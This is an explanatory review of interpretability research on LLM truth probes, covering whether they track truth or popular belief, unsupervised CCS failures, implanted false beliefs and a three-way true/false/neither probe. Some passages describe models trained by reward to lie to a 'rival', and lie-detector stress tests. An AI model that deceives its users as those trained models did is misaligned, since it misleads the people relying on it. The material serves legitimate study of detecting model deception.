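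Ying and colleagues tested truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B on definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement usually picks up a mixture of both.

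But a probe can work on every dataset it was trained on without having found a general representation of truth. Suppose truth changes only the first number of an activation for trivia, and only the second for arithmetic. The direction (1, 1) then separates true from false statements in both, even though truth is represented separately in each. Azizian and colleagues found that adding their separately trained probes together worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, as we would expect if the directions were mostly separate.

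A better test is to train probes on some kinds of task and test them on others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on eight from different kinds of task. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, the probes reached about 70% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA reached 54% on the same eight datasets. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it also performed well below one trained on the seventh. Some of what probes learn carries over to new tasks, but they perform much worse there than within a single dataset, where their scores are near-perfect.

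The ethical statements also leave some doubt about what the shared direction represents. The label for "I told the jury the correct information", for example, depends on whether the behaviour is acceptable, not on whether anyone did it. Transfer from facts to such sentences suggests that the probes respond to something broader than factual truth, perhaps a general distinction between right and wrong answers. The model may make little use of the most general directions. In steering tests on Llama 3.1 8B, most specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

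### Unfamiliar wording

Transfer tests usually apply an old probe to new statements, so a failure may be due to the probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this problem by training a new probe each time they changed the wording. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained more than 2,000 probes across four datasets and ten models.

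Perplexity measures how unusual a statement is for a model. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. On simple true or false statements, probes on the original wording had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. As perplexity rose, new probes separated true from false statements less well. Most models behaved similarly, but the standardised slope ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. The decline was therefore steepest in the largest model, although other studies found that probes transfer better in larger models.

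Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training text. The effects of some changes have a simpler explanation, since a typo in a city's name may leave the model unsure which city the sentence is about. Translation is stronger evidence because it preserves the meaning. It reduced separability considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity cannot be the whole explanation. Negation did not harm newly trained non-linear probes, which supports the view that earlier failures on negated statements came from how the probes were trained.

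### Comparing probes with the model's answers

Liu and colleagues compared their probes with asking the model whether an answer was correct or wrong, and with applying a cut-off to the probability the model gave the answer's text. The table shows average accuracy on the eight held-out datasets. The probe results are for difference-in-means probes.

| Model | Asking the model | Probability of the text | Probe |
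|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b-chat | 64.8% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 59.1% | 64.3% | 77.1% |
| LLaMA2-13b-chat | 72.7% | 66.1% | 73.9% |

The probe's advantage over asking the model directly was 18 points in Mistral-7b, a base model not trained as an assistant, but only 1.2 points in LLaMA2-13b-chat. Much of the gap may therefore reflect a model's difficulty answering in the required form, rather than information that it represents but does not output. The advantage also depends on the probe's training data. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82% on that dataset, compared with 63% for asking, but only 54% on the other datasets, where asking also scored 63%.

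For simple statements, probes do little better than the model's own answers. Haller and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B six examples and then asked it whether statements were true or false. On the original wording, its output probabilities and the probes both separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. With unusual wording, however, the performance of the output probabilities declined faster than that of the probes.

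Armstrong and colleagues report much larger advantages, but they compared their directions only with the probability of the answer's text, which also depends on how common the wording is. On science questions in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction classified individual answers with an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the text's probability. On TruthfulQA, the most probable answer was correct 29 to 40% of the time, and using a direction from 50 TruthfulQA examples raised accuracy to between 72 and 81%. In the three smallest models, a direction from science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points. Most of the gain therefore required examples from TruthfulQA, and a probe trained on those may pick up how the dataset phrases correct answers as well as whether the model represents them as true.

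Results on answers that models write themselves are mixed. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five generated answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing perfectly among the five would have given 46.7%. Bao and colleagues had more success using a probe to discard doubtful answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of trivia questions correctly. The probe accepted 80% of its answers, and 64% of those were correct. Hidden states can therefore be used to improve the accuracy of a model's answers, but in these studies the benefit varied greatly with the model, the task and the probe's training data.

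### Applying the evidence to other statements

The rule that statements must be uncontroversial gives a probe clean labels, but it also removes the cases that would show what the probe measures. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let e be 1 if educated people believe it and −1 if they reject it. Suppose the probe's score is:

score = a × t + b × e

For uncontroversial statements, t and e are always equal, so the score is (a + b) × t. The training data can therefore determine a + b, but not a or b individually. A probe with a = 1 and b = 0 makes the same predictions on any uncontroversial statement as one with a = 0 and b = 1, so the two transfer equally well to new uncontroversial statements. For a true claim that educated people reject, the first gives 1 and the second −1. More topics, larger models and better transfer do not help distinguish these probes unless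 t and e differ for some of the statements.

On this evidence, a high score for a disputed claim means that its activation resembles those of uncontroversially true statements in whatever respect the probe learned. Showing that this respect is truth takes further evidence, and what evidence is possible depends on the kind of dispute. For human-caused warming, researchers have a reliable label despite the public disagreement, so they can check the score against it. For the cause of superconductivity in copper compounds, they have no label. They also have less reason to expect an accurate score, because judging such a claim means weighing many findings, and probes trained on simple facts did poorly when a model had to count five cities. For "Abortion is wrong", people disagree about whether there is a truth for the probe to detect, and transfer to ethical statements that almost everyone accepts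 does not resolve that disagreement.

A probe's reading can also depend on the choice of layer and prompt, which creates a practical difficulty for disputed claims. Poulis and colleagues could tell that their early-layer probes misjudged negated statements only because they knew where the cities were. If two probes gave "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" readings of 0.02 and 0.98, no label would show which one, if either, was right.

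## Truth compared with what is widely believed

Training a truth probe on uncontroversial statements doesn't show whether it responds to truth or to wide acceptance. How much this matters for disputed claims depends on what models represent and on whether researchers can find data in which truth and wide acceptance differ.

### The identification argument

The argument has three premises:

1. In the training statements, truth and wide acceptance coincide.
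2. Two probes that give the same scores to those statements get the same penalty for errors, whatever they respond to.
3. The model's activations contain a signal for wide acceptance, either alongside a signal for truth or instead of one.

So a probe can fit its training data perfectly by detecting whether a claim is widely accepted. The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because it is about what models represent. But it is plausible, because predicting what people will write often depends on what they believe.

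Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for truth (1 for true, −1 for false) and one for consensus (1 if most people accept the statement, −1 if most reject it). The table gives three probes' scores, assuming most people think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

| Statement | Truth, consensus | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia (training) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
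| Riga is in Peru (training) | −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The Great Wall is too narrow to see from the Moon | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | −1, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

All three probes give the true training statement a reading of 0.73 and the false one 0.27, so their penalties are identical. On the true but unpopular claim about the Great Wall, one probe is right, one is wrong, and the third gives a reading exactly at the cut-off.

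Logistic regression's usual penalty on large weights breaks the tie in favour of the third probe, the mixture, because its squared weights add up to 0.5, compared with 1 for each of the other two. The difference in means also weights the two numbers equally. If the consensus number were ±3 instead of ±1, both methods would give it three times the weight of the truth number, and it would contribute nine times as much to the score. What a probe measures therefore depends partly on how strongly the model represents each feature, which cannot be determined from the labels.

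The mixed probe also shows how a disputed claim could get a reading of 0.5 without the model representing any doubt or disagreement, because the contributions of truth and consensus cancel out.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) made an early version of this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They note that a probe learns to predict the labels, which match the truth only if the labellers made no mistakes. If the labellers share a popular misconception, a probe that detects popular belief will predict the labels better than one that detects truth. One dataset they used includes the statement that humans have five senses, which many people believe but is not clearly true.

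They list several properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". These agree on ordinary facts but can differ greatly on other claims. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would reject both statements about the Great Wall. If most Westerners share the misconception, a probe for "true or believed by most Westerners" would accept both, even though they contradict each other.

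Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training data can rule out only some of these properties. Ruling out the rest would take statements that researchers cannot confidently label, such as "Caesar invaded Gaul due to his ambition". Their argument is too pessimistic about popular belief, since researchers can label the Great Wall claim as false however many people believe it. It is more convincing about expert belief, because researchers usually take their labels from experts.

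Supporters of truth probes have largely accepted that the probes may not separate truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot use their statements to separate being true from being commonly believed or verifiable. Bao and colleagues think truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, because models learn by imitating human text.

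### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, seems to avoid the problem because it doesn't need labels to fit a probe. Researchers could therefore apply it directly to disputed claims. They give the model each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They standardise the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a reading p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, and training minimises the sum of this loss over all questions:

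loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the CCS loss is zero when the two readings add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term penalises readings near 0.5. It is 0.25 for readings of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann note that this pushes readings towards 0 or 1 whatever the model's own degree of belief. CCS would therefore tend to give even a finely balanced claim a confident reading.

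Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe would have zero loss if it gave p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. A probe that tracked whether most people would answer yes could also have zero loss. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them.

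Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for training truth probes without labels, can find features other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

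In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert everyone agrees with, and attributed a randomly chosen opinion of each review to her. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried leaving Alice's opinion implicit. She gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but correct answers about everything else. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although the other methods mostly gave the correct one.

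These results are better evidence against CCS than for the third premise of the identification argument. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could match Alice's explicit opinion by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice, even if the model does not represent her beliefs. They expect models to have features for the beliefs of different cultures, famous people and other groups, because these would help predict internet text, but they did not look for such features in their experiments.

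CCS can also fail without added distraction. Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30B. Linear probes reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but classified only 53 to 56% of the statements correctly.

### Evidence that could separate truth from belief

A truth probe's success on new subjects counts against the simplest consensus explanation, which is that the probe tracks how many people believe a statement. Most people have no opinion about what the Spanish word "nariz" means, so the number of believers can't explain the probe's success on such statements. But the probe could instead be tracking whether reference works support a statement, and that would transfer to new subjects just as well as truth.

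Negation let Marks and Tegmark reject the probability of the text as an explanation, but it does little to separate truth from consensus. People who accept a claim generally reject its negation, so negating a statement reverses both together. Joining uncontested statements with "and" or "or" doesn't separate them either.

Data in which truth and belief differ would help separate the two. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used beliefs from the past to create such data. They trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on Marks and Tegmark's statements, then tested it on claims written for 15 historical figures and types of people, without telling the model to play a role.

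| Kind of claim | Average probe score |
|---|---|
| Accepted then, true today | +0.41 |
| Accepted then, false today (light waves travel through the aether) | −1.10 |
| Rejected then, false today | −0.97 |

The truth probe scored discredited beliefs about as low as claims that people of the time would have rejected. A second probe, trained to separate these two kinds of falsehood, was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model's activations therefore contained information related to past acceptance, but the truth probe hardly used it.

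This rules out widespread belief in the past as the explanation, but not present belief. Sturgeon and colleagues told a language model to follow modern consensus when writing the statements and to leave out anything still debatable, so truth and present-day belief still coincide in their data. For example, modern texts usually describe the aether as a discredited idea.

The choice of training data can also help a probe distinguish truth from properties that often accompany it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe trained on examples in which truthful answers were not always the likely ones or the ones that followed instructions. On a test where truth was negatively correlated with likelihood and instruction-following, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.976, far above earlier probes. Its AUROC was at least 0.900 across three models and two test conditions. This confirms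 that earlier probes had relied partly on likelihood or instruction-following, but the study did not separate truth from consensus.

### When two labels always coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the identification problem in a setting where both labels are known. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe fitted on those trials is identical to one fitted to detect the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

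On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUROCs for the two labels add up to 1. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 for the truth, so the activations still contained information about which answer was true.

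A probe can still learn the truth despite perfect aliasing in its training data. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. But success on ally trials did not predict whether a probe had learned the truth. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified new ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials.

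Uncontroversial statements are like the ally trials, so the corresponding remedy is to add popular misconceptions to a probe's training data and label them by the evidence. Jayabahu's results leave some doubt about how well this would work. The combined training set had about twice as many examples and included truth labels for the rival trials, so some of the improvement may not have come from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probes may have detected a stored copy of it rather than a judgement. In two tests where Llama 3.1 8B had to infer the bit, probes fitted on both kinds of trial reached 0.87 and 0.96.

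Misconceptions would help separate truth from popular belief, but not from expert opinion. Nobody can currently label a claim "true but rejected by the experts" without disagreeing with the experts. Researchers could instead use claims on which experts later changed their minds, and test a model whose training text ends before the change. But that text would mostly contain evidence for the old view, so researchers could not tell whether a high score for that view reflected the experts' opinion or the model's own assessment of the same incomplete evidence.

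### How predicting text could produce a truth signal

Models learn to predict text whether or not it is true, so it is not obvious why they would develop a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest they do so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page says the moon landing was a hoax, a later sentence is more likely than usual to say the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the rest of the page better.

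They tested the idea on artificial texts that each contained two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. In a proportion ρ of the texts both facts were correct, and in the rest the researchers replaced both answers with random ones. A model that has memorised the facts but doesn't check the first one can only give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first fact can be almost certain of the second when the first is correct, and spread its probability widely when it is not. With many possible answers, the average saving is:

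saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

The saving is 1 bit when half of the texts are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with the smaller saving, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a linear probe could separate correct texts from incorrect ones after about 7,500. Small models trained on simple English sentences showed the same two stages.

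Ravfogel and colleagues also found that putting two false sentences before a question, instead of true ones, lowered Llama 3 8B's probability for the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. Adding the truth direction to the activations raised that probability again.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of 2,913 news articles, pairs of events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But in this labelling scheme, "certainly false" means that the article presents the event as not having happened. An accurate report that two meetings did not take place would contain two such events, so the result may reflect clustering of denials rather than of false claims.

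In the artificial experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues define the "true" answer as the one that appears most often with a subject in the training text. If 99% of the texts gave Rome as the capital of France, the same process would produce a direction that marked "Paris" as false. This mechanism therefore explains how a model could learn to recognise agreement with most of its training text, which matches truth only when most of the text is right.

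Ravfogel and colleagues did not test disputed claims, so the predictions here are inferred from the theory. Suppose two communities assert opposite claims on many subjects, and each writes half of the texts. Knowing which community wrote a text would save 1 bit on each disputed claim, the largest saving the formula allows. We would therefore expect the model to learn a direction for the community, separate from any general truth direction. A truth probe might also favour one side if that side's claims appear more often near accurate statements about uncontested facts. The probe's score would then reflect the kind of text in which a claim usually appears, even if the claim were wrong.

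*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides some indirect support. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, then measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution compared with all possible incorrect ones. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when the errors followed one consistent false rule, or 49.3% after correcting for solution length.

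In those experiments, prediction alone did not make the models prefer truth to an equally common and consistent falsehood. The claims of an organised community may resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors. But the result did not hold for every consistent rule, and the correct solution scored 55.6% against one that changed only one step of each calculation. Krestnikov measured only the models' output probabilities, not their internal representations.

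### Implanted facts and conspiracy theories

Researchers can also test the effect of training text by changing it. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents for one claim at a time, mixed with ordinary web text. The claims ranged from plausible news events to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

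Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on ordinary facts and applied it to the altered models. For most claims, the probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were the most obviously false claims. A truth probe can therefore give a falsehood a high score if the model has learned it from enough documents.

This doesn't show that the probe detects consensus instead of what the model itself treats as true. The documents presented each claim as established knowledge, so they probably changed both what the model treats as true and what it represents as widely believed. Separating the two would require documents that argue for a claim while saying that most people reject it.

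When Slocum and colleagues used a persuasive system prompt to assert the false claims, the probe again classified most of them as true. But prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged, while models trained on the documents usually defended them. A high probe reading therefore does not show how firmly a model will maintain a claim.

*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to the case of communities with opposing beliefs. It trained copies of Qwen3-32B on texts about four "worlds" with conflicting claims, then scored the claims in each copy with a single truth probe fitted before this training. Negating the claims lowered the scores for a copy's own world and raised those for the other three, in all 12 cases that could be tested. The probe still separated ordinary true and false statements in every copy, with an AUROC of at least 0.94. The same probe can therefore score a world's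 claims above their negations in one model and below them in another, depending on the models' training. Real training text would mix the communities in one model, which this experiment did not test.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences between implanted falsehoods and genuine facts by training probes to separate true from false in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 20 false and 20 true claims that they had implanted in the model, along with 20 subjects they had not altered. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The detections show that the activations differed, but not that the model disbelieved the claims.

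To find out what such a probe had learned, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responded to conspiracy theories and unsubstantiated claims, including text about whether the September 11 attacks were an "inside job", whether nuclear bombs exist, and whether low-frequency sound makes people ill. Its alignment with the probe's direction was −0.29, so a claim that activated it would tend to get a lower truth score.

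This feature may indicate that a model represents a claim's reputation as well as its truth. It responds to theories that the evidence refutes and also to the illness claim, for which the example text describes the evidence as mixed. However, the examples are answers that explain the lack of evidence, so the feature may respond more to the language of debunking than to the claims themselves. The researchers also trained the probe specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, so ordinary truth probes may use this feature differently.

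The probe also aligned positively with features for what is normal and what is traditional (0.34 and 0.31). Slocum and colleagues suspect this is because their documents often described the implanted claims as surprising. A probe that relies on such features would tend to score unusual-sounding claims low, including true ones that most people reject.

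## Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe trained on two labels can only classify statements as true or false, so it can't show whether a model has a separate category for statements it has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes with a third label, "neither", and found a third signal in all 16 models they tested. They also list contested claims among the statements that two-class probes cannot represent. If contested claims produce this third signal, a probe could identify them without researchers having to decide which side is right.

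### How much support makes a statement true

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the three labels by the support that a statement φ has in K, the information a model retained from training:

- φ is true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither true nor false if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(not φ | K) < ξ.

The definition allows any value above 0 and up to 1 for the thresholds ζ and ξ. If both are 0.8, a claim with a probability of 0.55, whose negation has a probability of 0.45, is neither true nor false. With thresholds of 0.5, the same claim would be true.

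The label also depends on what P measures. If P is an ordinary probability, the values for a claim and its negation add up to 1, so strong evidence on both sides has to cancel out. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that the two values always add up to 1. Without that assumption, P could measure support for each side separately, like a count of the papers for and against a claim. The table applies both interpretations to invented numbers.

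| Statement | P measures | Claim | Negation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | Either | 0.99 | 0.01 | True |
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | Probability | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither |
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | Separate support | 0.85 | 0.85 | True and false |
| Staakess is in Marbate (both invented) | Probability | 0.01 | 0.99 | False |
| Staakess is in Marbate (both invented) | Separate support | 0.02 | 0.02 | Neither |

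Judged by its probability, the claim about Staakess is almost certainly false, because there are about 200 countries and an unknown city is unlikely to be in any particular one. If support for and against the claim is measured separately, there is almost none on either side, which is what "neither" is meant to capture. By this measure, the minimum-wage claim passes both thresholds, so the definition makes it both true and false. Some logicians use a fourth value, "both", for such cases, but these probes have no label for it.

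Insufficient support for either side is therefore different from strong support for both. With these numbers, the disputed claim and the invented city get different labels under both interpretations. They would get the same label if the evidence for each side of the dispute were moderate, say 0.6.

### What a middle score means

A two-class probe has one direction and one cut-off, so every activation that is not exactly at the cut-off counts as true or false. Nothing in the training determines where a third kind of statement will land. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for truth and one for familiarity, and compare two probes:

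| Statement | Activation | Weights (1, ½), offset −½ | Weights (1, −½), offset ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia (training) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Riga is in Peru (training) | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Staakess is in Marbate | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 |

Both probes fit the training statements equally well, but one gives the invented statement the same score as a false statement, and the other gives it the same score as a true one. A penalty on large weights would favour a probe that ignores familiarity, and that probe would score the invented statement at the cut-off. But in real training sets, some statements are more familiar than others, and any chance correlation between familiarity and truth gives familiarity some weight.

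A reading of 0.5 is also hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that it could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate true from false in that part of the activation space. They call for calibrated probes, whose readings match how often statements are true. But calibration alone does not show which explanation is right. If half the statements in a set are true, a probe that gives 0.5 to every statement is perfectly calibrated, although it cannot tell which ones are true. Testing the probe on similar statements with known answers would be more informative. If it separates true from false among settled claims about wages and employment, a reading of 0.5 for the minimum-wage claim is less likely to be a failure of the probe.

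The meaning of 0.5 also depends on how researchers build the probe. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation from each activation and fit their probes without an offset, so a statement gets 0.5 when it is as far along the truth direction as the average statement, whatever the reason.

Scores based on a model's answers have a similar problem. Haller and colleagues ask the model to choose A for "correct" or B for "incorrect", then divide the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. The score is 0.5 whether the model gives each letter a probability of 0.49 or gives each 0.01 and puts the other 0.98 on something else, such as a refusal to answer.

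### Learning from every token

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call their method sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It uses the activations of all the tokens, not just the last one, and learns which are informative. It is built from support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap.

Training a probe for "true" takes three steps:

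1. The researchers fit a classifier to whole statements. Every token of a false or neither statement should score −1 or less. A true statement needs only one token that scores +1, so the classifier has a weaker target for the average of its tokens. For the eight tokens of the Riga sentence, the target is (1 − 7) / 8 = −0.75.
2. They use this classifier to score every token in the true statements. A token gets a positive label if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". All other tokens, including "The city of Riga is in", get a negative label.
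3. They discard the grouping into statements and fit an ordinary support vector machine to the relabelled tokens.

The researchers repeat this for "false" and "neither", which gives three probes that each separate one class from the other two. To combine the probes, they rescale the three scores, raise e to the power of each, and divide each result by the sum of all three. Rescaled scores of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of 0.84 for true, 0.11 for false and 0.04 for neither.

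### Prediction sets

The final step, conformal prediction, turns these probabilities into a set of plausible labels. It needs a calibration set of labelled statements that the researchers did not use for training. For each of these, they calculate how poorly the correct label fits:

misfit = (1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)) / 2

A misfit of 0 means that the probe gives the label all the probability, and 1 means that it gives all of it to another label. For a new statement, the researchers calculate the misfit of each possible label and compare it with the calibration statements:

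share = (1 + number of calibration misfits at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration statements)

A label stays in the set if its share is above 0.1. Suppose the two highest misfits among 19 calibration statements are 0.70 and 0.40. A label with a misfit of 0.40 then has a share of at least 3/20 = 0.15 and stays, while a label with a higher misfit has a share of at most 2/20 = 0.10 and drops out.

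| New statement | Probabilities (true, false, neither) | Misfits (true, false, neither) | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly true | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.86, 0.90 | True |
| Clearly neither | 0.03, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.07 | Neither |
| Nearly tied | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.72 | Empty |

The probe abstains if the set is empty or has more than one label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret several labels as uncertainty, and an empty set as a sign that the statement is too unusual to classify. But a single three-class probe cannot make this distinction with their formula, because the leading label always has a misfit of at most 0.5 and the other labels have at least 0.5. If the cut-off is below 0.5, as it is for probes with more than about 90% accuracy on the calibration set, no set can contain two labels. If it is above 0.5, no set can be empty. With a cut-off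 of 0.60, for example, the nearly tied statement would get the set "true or false" instead of an empty one.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set of labels it predicts contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee requires the new statements to be exchangeable with the calibration statements, which roughly means that both come from the same source. It would not cover disputed political claims if the calibration statements were all about cities. A claim with no agreed answer also has no correct label for the set to contain.

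### Cities, drugs and words that do not exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven were base models and nine were chat models. The three datasets contained 22,655 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half were negated.

The 6,252 "neither" statements were about things that do not exist. To invent names, the researchers broke real ones into short sequences of letters and recombined them at random. They then searched databases and dictionaries, as well as Google for places, medicines and diseases, and removed names that turned out to be real. Of 500 invented city names, 219 remained. Examples of the statements are "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Both names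 in each statement are invented, so no statement places an invented city in a real country.

Three of the methods the researchers compared were probes trained only on true and false statements. The researchers used conformal prediction to add a "neither" option to these probes, counting a statement as neither unless its prediction set contained exactly one label. In effect, a statement counted as neither when its score fell within a band around the cut-off. The probes could therefore identify invented statements only if those statements scored between the true and the false ones.

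Most of the invented statements did not score there. The table shows the results for invented cities in two versions of Gemma 2 9B. The polarity probe is a two-class probe that also uses a direction for whether a statement is negated.

| Method | Version | True | False | Neither or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Base | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Difference in means | Chat | 79% | 19% | 2% |
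| Polarity probe | Base | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Polarity probe | Chat | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Asking the model | Base | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Asking the model | Chat | 6% | 45% | 49% |
| sAwMIL | Base | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| sAwMIL | Chat | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both two-class probes mostly classified the invented statements as false in the base model and as true in the chat model. We would expect this if the probes' training left the position of such statements to chance. In the chat model, the polarity probe classified nearly all the statements as true, negated or not, even though a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A confident output from a two-class probe may therefore carry no information about a statement unlike those in its training set.

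The base model also answered "neither" for 39% of the true statements about real cities, which makes its 95% less impressive. Other models varied widely in how often they gave that answer. For invented cities, Mistral 7B Instruct gave it 90% of the time and Llama 3 8B almost never did. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 94% of the statements about invented words as false. About half of those statements were negated, so it must have rejected most of the negated ones too. Rejecting both a claim and its negation is consistent with the model lacking support for either, even though it doesn't answer "neither".

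sAwMIL classified 94 to 100% of the invented statements as neither in every combination of model and dataset. It made this mistake for at most 4% of the true or false statements. Telling true from false was harder. On statements about medicines, it typically classified about 10% of the true statements as false.

### How much the third label explains

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. On datasets they were not trained on, the difference-in-means probes averaged 0.21 to 0.43, depending on the training set. sAwMIL averaged 0.82 to 0.88, but the comparison favours sAwMIL in two ways. Its training data included invented statements, while the two-class probes' training data did not. The researchers also excluded statements on which sAwMIL abstained, but counted the two-class probes' abstentions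 as answers of "neither", which are wrong for any true or false statement.

It is fairer to compare sAwMIL with an ordinary three-class support vector machine that uses only the last token and never abstains. The figures for sAwMIL here include the statements on which it would have abstained.

| Training set | Last-token support vector machine | sAwMIL without abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.61 | 0.63 |
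| Medicines | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Words | 0.77 | 0.81 |

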